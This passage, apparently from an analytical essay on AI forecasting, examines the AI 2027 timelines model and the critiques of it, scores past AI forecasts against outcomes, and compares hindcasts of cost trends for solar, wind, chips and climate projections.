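Two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, provide limited but useful evidence for this proportional growth. Their horizons rose roughly as a power of training compute over about four orders of magnitude, levelling off somewhat at the top. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model assumes there will be no explosion driven by software alone, so it can't be used to judge whether one will happen.

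### The dispute over AI 2027

The sharpest public argument about these models was over an earlier one, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. One of its methods started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and extrapolated to the horizon such a coder would need. It assigned much of the probability to a superexponential curve, in which the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

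A physicist who writes as titotal examined the code. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, pointed out that this curve becomes infinite after

first doubling time / reduction per doubling = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The formula doesn't include the starting horizon, so an AI that could do only nanosecond-long tasks in 2025 would still be able to do trillion-year tasks before the end of 2029. The 10% figure was one of the most influential numbers in the model, but the team gave it no uncertainty range.

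The reasons for choosing a superexponential curve were also weak. The team argued that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks takes few extra skills. titotal doubted this for people and even more for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks than long ones to learn from. The team also noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, but this would make recent progress look faster than it was, which weakens the case for a superexponential curve. Lifland agreed to remove that argument.

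The model also had little empirical support. When titotal ran the superexponential curve backwards, it fitted METR's earlier results poorly.

The team's reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, attributed the poor fit largely to a bug that titotal had found. Fixing it moved the median about nine months later. Together with other corrections, some suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, the fix moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

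The team defended the superexponential curve with two arguments. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, and steady exponential growth never reaches infinity. Second, long projects rely on many of the same skills, so an AI that acquires those skills should improve at many long tasks at once.

In the nanosecond example, the team said, lowering the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. It argued that how hard the next doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is, so a less capable AI should start further back on the same curve.

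The argument from infinite horizons shows that the curve must steepen at some point if such an AI ever arrives, but growth could stay exponential until shortly before its arrival. Lifland also estimated the reduction in doubling time by intuition, without checking what the answers implied for the curve. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks gave about 7% per doubling, and comparing weeks with years gave about 30%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, applying the 7% reduction throughout puts the infinite horizon 64 months away, while applying 30% puts it 15 months away.

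The two sides also disagreed about what a model is for. titotal wanted strong theoretical reasons or tests against data before anyone made decisions based on a model, and declined to offer an alternative because it would probably be just as shaky. The team answered that people can't avoid making decisions that depend on a guess about AI. Someone choosing whether to go to law school, for example, already relies on one, even if the guess is only that AI won't matter. The team argued for publishing a "least bad" model because others could then see its reasoning and correct it, as titotal had.

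Other readers took intermediate positions. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the criticism but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* also accepts much of the critique. Its author had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code.

Parker's distinction between purposes applies here. The corrected model could still support the claim that a superhuman coder might arrive by 2027, which is what the team needed to justify the scenario. titotal's objections do much more damage to the exact probability, which changed by 25 percentage points after the corrections.

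The team doesn't use the raw probabilities as its final forecast. In *AI 2027*, Lifland moved his model's median from December 2028 to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. In August 2026, Halstead lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Thompson and Smith recommend this kind of expert judgement when direct tests are impossible, and Lifland's adjustment was in the same direction as the later corrections. But other people can't reproduce an intuition or check it for bugs, so it helps that the team publishes its forecasts from before and after the adjustment.

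### Why the team changed its anchor

By August 2026 the team doubted that time horizons could support the forecast. In the 2025 model, Lifland required a horizon of ten years for a superhuman coder, while his colleague Nikola required six weeks. The two thresholds differ by a factor of about 80, or 6.3 doublings, so they would give dates almost two years apart even if everyone agreed on the data and on a doubling time of 3.6 months. The team also couldn't settle whether horizon growth was superexponential.

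The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two alternatives. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The choice of threshold affects the forecast less than it does with time horizons, because requiring a 40-fold speed-up instead of Kokotajlo's 20-fold adds only about one doubling, or five months. It is also much easier to explain why a particular speed-up would make human programmers unnecessary than why a particular time horizon would. But the current speed-up is harder to measure than the current time horizon.

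The other alternative is revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the team extrapolates that relation to the revenue it would expect when an Automated Coder arrives. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much compute a company uses to serve customers. Nobody knows what revenue threshold to use, and if revenue grows sixfold a year, a tenfold disagreement about the threshold moves the date by about 15 months.

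The team gives coding uplift the most weight and combines all three. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives these dates for the Automated Coder, after each forecaster's own adjustments:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

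All three use the same model and largely agree about how soon the Automated Coder could arrive, but their 90% dates are up to 40 years apart. The differences come from their parameters and adjustments, so people who quote "the model's" forecast should say whose it is.

### Whether the models' agreement is evidence

Kokotajlo was struck that the three anchors gave nearly the same answer, and this made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the parameters before calculating the dates, which makes the agreement more informative. But one person made all the guesses, and the team acknowledges that existing views may have subconsciously influenced the guesses. Lifland had seen the simpler uplift model's results before choosing the uplift parameters. The three versions also share projections of compute and staff and a treatment of research feedback, so an error in any of these would affect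 all three.

The models also build on one another. Davidson took the approach to compute requirements from Cotra, and the AI Futures Project took many modelling choices from Davidson. Kwa simplified the AI Futures Model and found that its conclusions were fairly robust to the simplification. This is good evidence that many of the extra parameters make little difference, but not that the structure the two models share is right. The Direct Approach is more independent because it derives its compute requirement from the scaling law, though it still needs projections of spending, hardware and algorithms.

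The causal mechanisms in these models are better supported, since more compute lowers loss and automation frees researchers for other work. Modellers can measure some of the links separately, and an explicit model lets critics find mistakes they would miss in an intuitive forecast. But the link from effective compute to the automation of research is still mostly guesswork, and splitting the curve for that link in two moved the date in Kwa's model by five years.

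Out-of-sample evidence is weaker still. Analysts have checked the models' projections of inputs and some intermediate results, but not their arrival dates for the milestones. Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks resolved forecasts and independent validation, among other things. They recommend that institutions independent of AI companies test influential models as thoroughly as climate and economic models are tested. These tests would find coding errors and fragile assumptions sooner, even though nobody could yet test the arrival dates themselves.

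Finally, the forecasts depend on conditions that people can change. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has explicitly forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its dates therefore exclude delays from government action to slow AI, so predicting when an Automated Coder will actually arrive also requires estimating the chance and length of such delays.

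## Track record: AI forecasts whose dates have passed

Most arrival dates from compute models are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. But the dates of some shorter-term forecasts, often made by the people who built those models, have passed. These forecasts show how well forecasters can extend AI trends by a year or so, and which mistakes they tend to make.

### What makes a fair test

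A forecaster who wants a fair test says in advance what someone will measure, on what date, and how likely each result is. For yes-or-no questions, a common measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

The Brier score for a yes-or-no forecast is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, while giving 2% to something that then happens scores about 0.96. For a quantity, the forecaster can state a range, such as the 20th to 80th percentiles. If the forecaster is well calibrated, outcomes should fall within that range about 60% of the time, so a single hit or miss shows little.

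Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record of predicting sunrise would impress nobody, so it is more useful to compare forecasters who answered the same questions. Their scores can also be compared with the score from extending a simple trend line.

Defining a forecast's outcome in advance is hard. One survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion during 2025, but OpenAI dropped that category in April, so the question could not be resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced an expert panel's first results, had to be revised because it framed one question incorrectly. Some forecasts are too vague to score. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had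 to supply its own definition before putting the chance of that happening at about 6%.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The longest 50% time horizon METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so continuing the trend would give just under 20 hours by the end of December. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

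Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

The year isn't quite over, but the outcome is fairly clear. METR's November update put the best models at about a working week, or 40 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach roughly 50 hours by 31 December. The January median was about half that likely result, which is somewhat above the forecast range. A well-calibrated forecaster should expect a result above the 80th percentile one time in five. The March guess seems to have been too high by about as much as the January median was too low.

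The second verdict is less certain than the first, because Cotra's January forecast was about the figure METR would report, while her March guess was about what the models could actually do. ErnestScribbler found that human task times could introduce a 2.3-fold error, so a reported 40 hours might mean anything from 17 to 92.

METR also changed its tasks during the year. Two weeks after Cotra's forecast, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave new estimates for 14 of 33 models, mostly within the old confidence intervals. METR then added longer tasks in November. Cotra had expected new tasks and chose not to adjust for them.

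At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought there was a plausible case for very fast AI progress, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. In his August review, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Progress was faster than the long-run rate but well short of the fast case. He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

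He also predicted that the time horizon would double about every 170 days for the next two years. That implies a horizon by late November 2026 of about 15 hours if we start from GPT-5's original estimate, or about 24 hours if we start from METR's revised one, both well below 40 hours.

In 2026, writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, to just under 30%. Within about a year and a half, his estimate had fallen from 25% to 15% and then risen above 25%. Each change was a reasonable response to new data. But a reader who relied only on the August estimate of 15% would have seen a careful forecaster becoming more sceptical shortly before progress sped up.

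### A model meets a surprise

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), its researchers had moved their dates further into the future during 2025, then moved them earlier.

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April revision | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
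| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

New measurements explain only part of the April change. The AI Futures Project shortened its estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That removed 1.6 doublings from his forecast, or more than six months at his new rate, which someone checking only the trend would miss.

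The third revision followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues inferred from the doubled pace and AI's estimated 80% share of the acceleration that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which matches 2^0.8. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the team's three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

This counts against the model, but how much depends on the outcome, which is uncertain. METR's wider range for the overall pace, 1.3 to 3, gives an AI speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4 by the same calculation, and outsiders can't narrow that range because of Anthropic's redactions. The team had published its distribution beforehand, but nobody had agreed to use METR's assessment as the test.

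The model's three anchors had agreed, but this gave no sign of the error because all three used the same treatment of how automation speeds up research. Davidson was surprised in the same direction.

The team then set the full model aside and used several simple extrapolations to forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher. This milestone is more demanding than an Automated Coder and is roughly the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using AI ones.

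| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
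| Davidson's simple model, assuming that software alone can drive an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| The old model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Several of these methods depend on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's accounts of its own work, so the cluster of dates in 2027 is weaker evidence than it would be if the six methods were independent. The staff reports may also be exaggerated, as the team acknowledges.

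### Can filtering repair the model?

For the last row, the team conditions the old model on the new estimate of the speed-up in November 2026. They run the model many times with different parameter values, keep only the runs that match the estimate, and take the forecast from those. Out of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 400 would show a speed-up of 1.7 or more.

If the model has the right form and only its parameter values were wrong, filtering the runs is correct, because it applies Bayes' rule within the model. But every surviving run has the same structure as the discarded ones. If the surprise came from something the model omits, filtering will adjust the parameters instead, and the new forecast will keep the mistake.

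An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose the team was 90% confident in the model's structure before the surprise, and the model gave the surprise a 4% chance. Suppose some unspecified alternative would have given it a 30% chance. The updated confidence in the structure is

(0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.30) = 55%

The filtered distribution is conditional on the structure being right and leaves out the other 45%. A forecaster who reports only that distribution will sound too sure.

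There is already a hint that the model doesn't fit the team's estimates well. The team estimated that AI's speed-up had been 1.2-fold in May. When the team also required runs to match that figure, the forecast moved later, because runs chosen to match only the November estimate usually grew faster than the two estimates together imply. The team looked for explanations, including changes to the model's form, but couldn't reach a strong conclusion.

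Events that a good model gives a 4% probability will sometimes happen, so it would be premature to abandon this one. But it has to predict something new to regain trust. The team could publish the speed-up that the surviving runs imply for spring 2027 and choose now which measurement to compare it with. The filtered model's median date, February 2027, is also close, but even a perfect model's median date has a 50% chance of passing before the event occurs.

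### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments on subjects such as geopolitics. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in areas including AI, climate and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of its 172 questions that have answers so far. Both groups expected much slower progress in AI than actually occurred.

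| What AI achieved | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Forecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress, however. The same participants expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate,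 but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

People who follow AI closely did better on the questions for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 of them, most of whom were recruited through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Value when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
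|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
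| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts erred in both directions, mostly by modest amounts. The forecasts of AI's effects on the world were much worse. Revenue was nearly double the median forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its median forecast. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated baseline, since the companies' true annualised revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even from that baseline, the two- to threefold growth that many respondents assumed would have given at most $19 billion.

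Some respondents also had an advantage on the benchmark questions because they answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, around the time the survey opened. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the SWE-bench score to almost 72%, which left later respondents with less progress to predict. Cotra answered about a week before the announcement and finished third. She overestimated almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, and predicted revenue of about $17 billion.

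A larger panel has since made forecasts for 2026. Its experts take some care over their answers: *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. In the spring, the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

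The experts' median almost exactly matches an extrapolation from the old seven-month doubling time. A four-month doubling time, already visible in METR's recent data, gives 6.4 hours. So the panel seems to have erred by using the wrong trend, or by discounting the faster one, rather than by trusting trends too much. The 80% horizon had probably reached about eight hours by November, while the median expert expected it to reach eight hours in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028.

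### Mathematics as a test case

Forecasts about mathematics can be compared with outcomes more precisely because people can usually agree on whether an answer or proof is correct. These forecasts are less accurate for targets closer to research than for benchmarks.

The median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was off by less than one percentage point. The 2022 Olympiad forecast was much less accurate, and it was also made three years ahead instead of one. The experts gave the Olympiad event nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, which matters to someone deciding whether to prepare for it. Their Brier scores, 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, make that difference look small.

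AI's results in research mathematics surprised even people who expected fast progress. In January 2026, Cotra was about 80% confident that AI would be able to solve the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad, and equally confident that it could not write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The earlier record for a whole year was four. The mathematics is well above the standard she had in mind, though what counts as "from scratch" is debatable.

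Extrapolating the number of solved problems would have done no better than Cotra's judgement. From 1992 to 2025, mathematicians resolved fewer than one problem per year from that list. FrontierMath scores were rising quickly, but nobody knew what score would correspond to solving famous open problems. Forecasters similarly don't know what time horizon would correspond to the Automated Coder.

In this case the harder milestone came sooner than forecast. In METR's November tests of judgement, by contrast, models still fell short, according to Newsroom America. The difference may be that even long, original proofs can be easy to check. Forecasters can't assume that moving from a benchmark to a different kind of achievement always causes delay.

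### Which forecasts people remember

Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote over a weekend in 2021. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) credits the scenario with correctly predicting, among other things, that chatbots would write notes to themselves before answering and that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The scenario's predictions about politics and culture mostly failed. AI propaganda had less effect than Kokotajlo feared, and the internet didn't split into separate ideological systems.

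The technical successes are impressive, but people found this scenario worth rereading because it came true. If 100 people each wrote a scenario with a 5% chance of being mostly right, the chance of at least one success would be over 99%. Surveys such as the AI Digest's avoid this selection effect by scoring everyone who took part, though their results still depend on who chose to answer.

People also remember forecasts as simpler than they were. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in a note added to *AI 2027* that 2027 was their single most likely year for superhuman AI and that their medians were later, but many people treat the scenario as a prediction that it would arrive that year. If AI research is fully automated in 2028, some readers will call the scenario wrong even though its authors' medians were close.

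How closely events have followed the scenario so far depends heavily on the measure. In its first grading, the team found events moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres, and that the speed-up from AI was only 17% of the prediction. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since passed the scenario's prediction. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70% to 90%, after dropping some older predictions. By November, the team thought AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

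Naam compared task lengths and reached the opposite conclusion. The horizons in the original scenario were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 114 times as long as Google's. Both comparisons can be right, since AI might speed up research a great deal while still failing many ordinary tasks. Nobody settled on a measure in 2025, so supporters and critics can each pick one that suits them. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its leading AI projects by mid-2026, which is easier to score and did not happen.

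### From one year to a distant milestone

A forecaster could pass every one-year test and still be badly wrong about 2030, because a good forecast for next year doesn't require a very precise doubling time. Doubling times of 170 and 110 days give horizons that differ by a factor of about 2.3 after one year, which is no larger than the systematic error in human task times. After four years, the horizons differ by a factor of about 26.

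The available records do little to show whose long-range views deserve trust. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy barely correlated with beliefs about long-term risk. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests one reason is that forecasters can agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they mean.

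In August 2025, Greenblatt's median estimate was that AI would take about two years to go from completing month-long tasks with 80% reliability to automating research engineering. He thought automating the rest of AI research would take another three months to a year and a half. He named the first of these steps as one of his biggest disagreements with Kokotajlo. No forecast whose date has passed tests how long either step will take.

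Short-run successes are still some evidence. Suppose one forecaster expects transformative AI by 2030 and another by 2045, and each year's results are 1.2 times as likely on the first view as on the second. Five years of independent results would multiply the odds in favour of the first view by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, raising someone's confidence in it from 50% to 71%. But the results aren't fully independent, because the same methods and companies produce them each year. Experts and superforecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress, which is a better reason to revise a forecast. Someone who underestimated progress on test scores in 2022 and on time horizons in 2026 should probably expect the next capability sooner than they instinctively would.

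Forecasters could make their distant predictions easier to judge by stating what they expect to happen before then. Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for naming a date, but also wanted intermediate predictions. A company that expects powerful AI in two years can say how long a task its models should be able to complete six months from now, how much of its research they should be doing in a year, and which results would make it abandon the date.

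## Other technologies and sciences: how past extrapolations fared

AI forecasts that have been checked against outcomes cover only a few years, but cost records for solar panels, transistors and industrial chemicals often cover decades. Researchers can use these records for hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened.

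### Hindcasting the cost of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. They applied the same model to all of them, a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, the drift μ is its average yearly change, and n(t) is random noise with standard deviation K. Without the noise, a negative μ would make costs fall exponentially. Because shocks accumulate, the forecast after an unexpectedly expensive year continues from the higher cost instead of returning to the earlier trend line.

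To forecast, they took the latest cost and extended the average change over the past m years. The expected squared error τ years ahead is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which would build up even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The second, τ²/m, comes from estimating the drift from a short record, and it exceeds the first once the forecast horizon is longer than the record. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of K.

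| Years ahead | Record of 5 yearly changes | Record of 10 | Record of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 5.7 |

Farmer and Lafond tested this with 6,391 hindcasts, each based on five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected, because a shock in one year tends to continue into the next. When they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well, though they had chosen the strength of the effect to fit those errors. They found no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but fewer technologies had records long enough to test.

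Their forecast for solar panels has since been tested. In 2013 panels cost $0.82 per watt and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year, which gives a median forecast of about $0.30 for 2023, with a typical error of a factor of two. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the 2023 cost at $0.26 in 2020 dollars, or a little less in 2013 dollars.

The hindcasts probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether it had improved, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have done. The 13 technologies they dropped include nuclear power, which became more expensive.

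### Experience curves and experts

In 1936, Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making aeroplanes fell by a constant factor each time cumulative production doubled. This relation is now called Wright's law, or the experience curve. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested it on 51 technologies. Its forecasts were only slightly better than those made by extrapolating costs over time, even though they used actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

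The two methods perform alike because cumulative production usually grows at a steady exponential rate, so it contains almost the same information as the date. For solar panels, the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year, and the logarithm of cost fell by 0.380 for each unit of that rise. Multiplying these figures gives a fall in the logarithm of cost of 0.121 a year, the same as the fall measured directly.

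Forecasting costs by date and forecasting them by production give different results when production growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if costs depend on the date, but $12 to $15 if costs depend on production, under plausible scenarios for cutting emissions. They leave open which method is better. AI forecasters have the same problem. Training compute has also grown steadily, so past data may not show whether capability depends on compute or the date.

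*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares forecasts from such formulas and from experts with the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. But both approaches were too pessimistic about most of the technologies, which the team thought was likely due to policy and market changes across the energy sector. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the team cautions against concluding that formulas always do better, because the technologies are related and the forecasts looked at most ten years ahead.

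Expert forecasts of wind power costs have changed quickly. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half what experts had predicted five years earlier. Experts may do better when they assess a technology's design instead of predicting its cost directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much customisation it needs, and researchers use data from other technologies to convert these ratings into rates of cost decline. For three energy technologies, the resulting ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs.

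### Moore's law and the trends beneath it

In 1965, Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he revised this to every two years, and people have been predicting the end of the trend ever since. In the 1980s, many engineers expected that printing circuits with light would fail once features shrank to about a micrometre. Later, people expected leaking current, the cost of factories or the size of atoms to end the trend.

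One trend beneath it did end. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and its voltage together. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

When each side of a transistor shrinks by a factor of 1.4, its area halves. Capacitance and voltage also fall by a factor of 1.4, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor therefore halves, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. But in the early 2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much without transistors leaking too much current. If voltage stays constant while everything else changes as before, each generation produces twice as much heat per square millimetre.

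Intel's fastest processors went from 5 MHz in 1978 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, doubling about every 2.7 years. Chipmakers then held clock speeds down. Extending the consistent trend of those 26 years to 2024 gives more than 600 GHz, about 100 times the roughly 6 GHz that the fastest desktop processors reached that year.

Transistor counts kept rising. A Pentium 4 from 2004 had 125 million transistors, while Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion, a doubling about every two years. But the H100 is also about seven times as large, so the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 2.8 years. Companies kept the overall trend going with new materials, new transistor shapes and bigger chips, and used the extra transistors to run many calculations in parallel.

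An aggregate trend can therefore outlast the mechanism that first produced it, if people have enough reason to pay for a replacement. Someone who understood the voltage problem in 2004 could have predicted that clock speeds would stop rising, but would have been wrong to conclude that computing would stop improving. Similarly, evidence that one way of improving AI is running out doesn't show that AI progress will stop. That evidence still matters to anyone who depends on that method, just as the end of faster clocks mattered to people whose programs couldn't run in parallel.

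Conversely, an aggregate trend can hide a part that has stopped improving. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, while installation and the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen in almost three decades of data. Suppose the two parts start at $100 each. After 30 years, the turbine costs about $29, the rest still costs $100, and the total is falling by less than 1% a year. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. They forecast no such floor for solar power, because both parts of its cost have fallen by about 12% a year.

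Trends can also speed up. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of space launches has followed Wright's law closely, but that each doubling of experience has reduced costs by more since about 2010 than it did before.

### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

Every exponential trend in a physical quantity must eventually slow. One reason METR rejected an S-curve for time horizons was that small differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. The growth rate of a simple S-curve shows why:

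growth rate = initial rate × (1 − current level / ceiling)

On a logistic curve, a technology at 1% of its ceiling grows at 99% of its initial rate, and one at 0.1% grows at 99.9%. The first can grow only another 100-fold and the second 1,000-fold, but a forecaster would have to measure the growth rate to within 1% to tell them apart.

Real data are much too noisy to reveal a ceiling well in advance. In Lafond and colleagues' records, the logarithm of yearly solar panel production rose by an average of 0.315 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.202, so a five-year average is uncertain by about 0.09 (0.202/√5). If production had been following a logistic curve, growth would have slowed by only 0.03 at a tenth of the ceiling. The slowdown wouldn't have reached twice the uncertainty until production had passed half the ceiling, when less than one doubling remained.

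Forecasts of solar power show how wrong a guess about the slowdown in growth can be. Baumgärtner and Farmer examined about 570 scenarios from the database behind the IPCC's sixth assessment report. In several, the world has less solar capacity in 2040 than it has today. Although these were presented as possible futures rather than the most likely ones, they were wrong about what was possible. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that most models of energy and the economy have underestimated how fast renewable energy would spread and overestimated its cost.

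Information from outside a growth curve can give a better estimate of its limit than the curve alone. At current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Chip supply and the size of the world economy similarly limit training compute, but they don't limit how much developers can achieve with a given amount of compute.

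### Climate projections and their inputs

Climate models offer a different test because they calculate a response from a mechanism instead of extending a trend. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed. Ten (59%) were consistent with observations.

A climate projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because the modeller guessed future emissions wrongly. Hausfather and colleagues separated the two errors by calculating warming per unit of forcing, where forcing is the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

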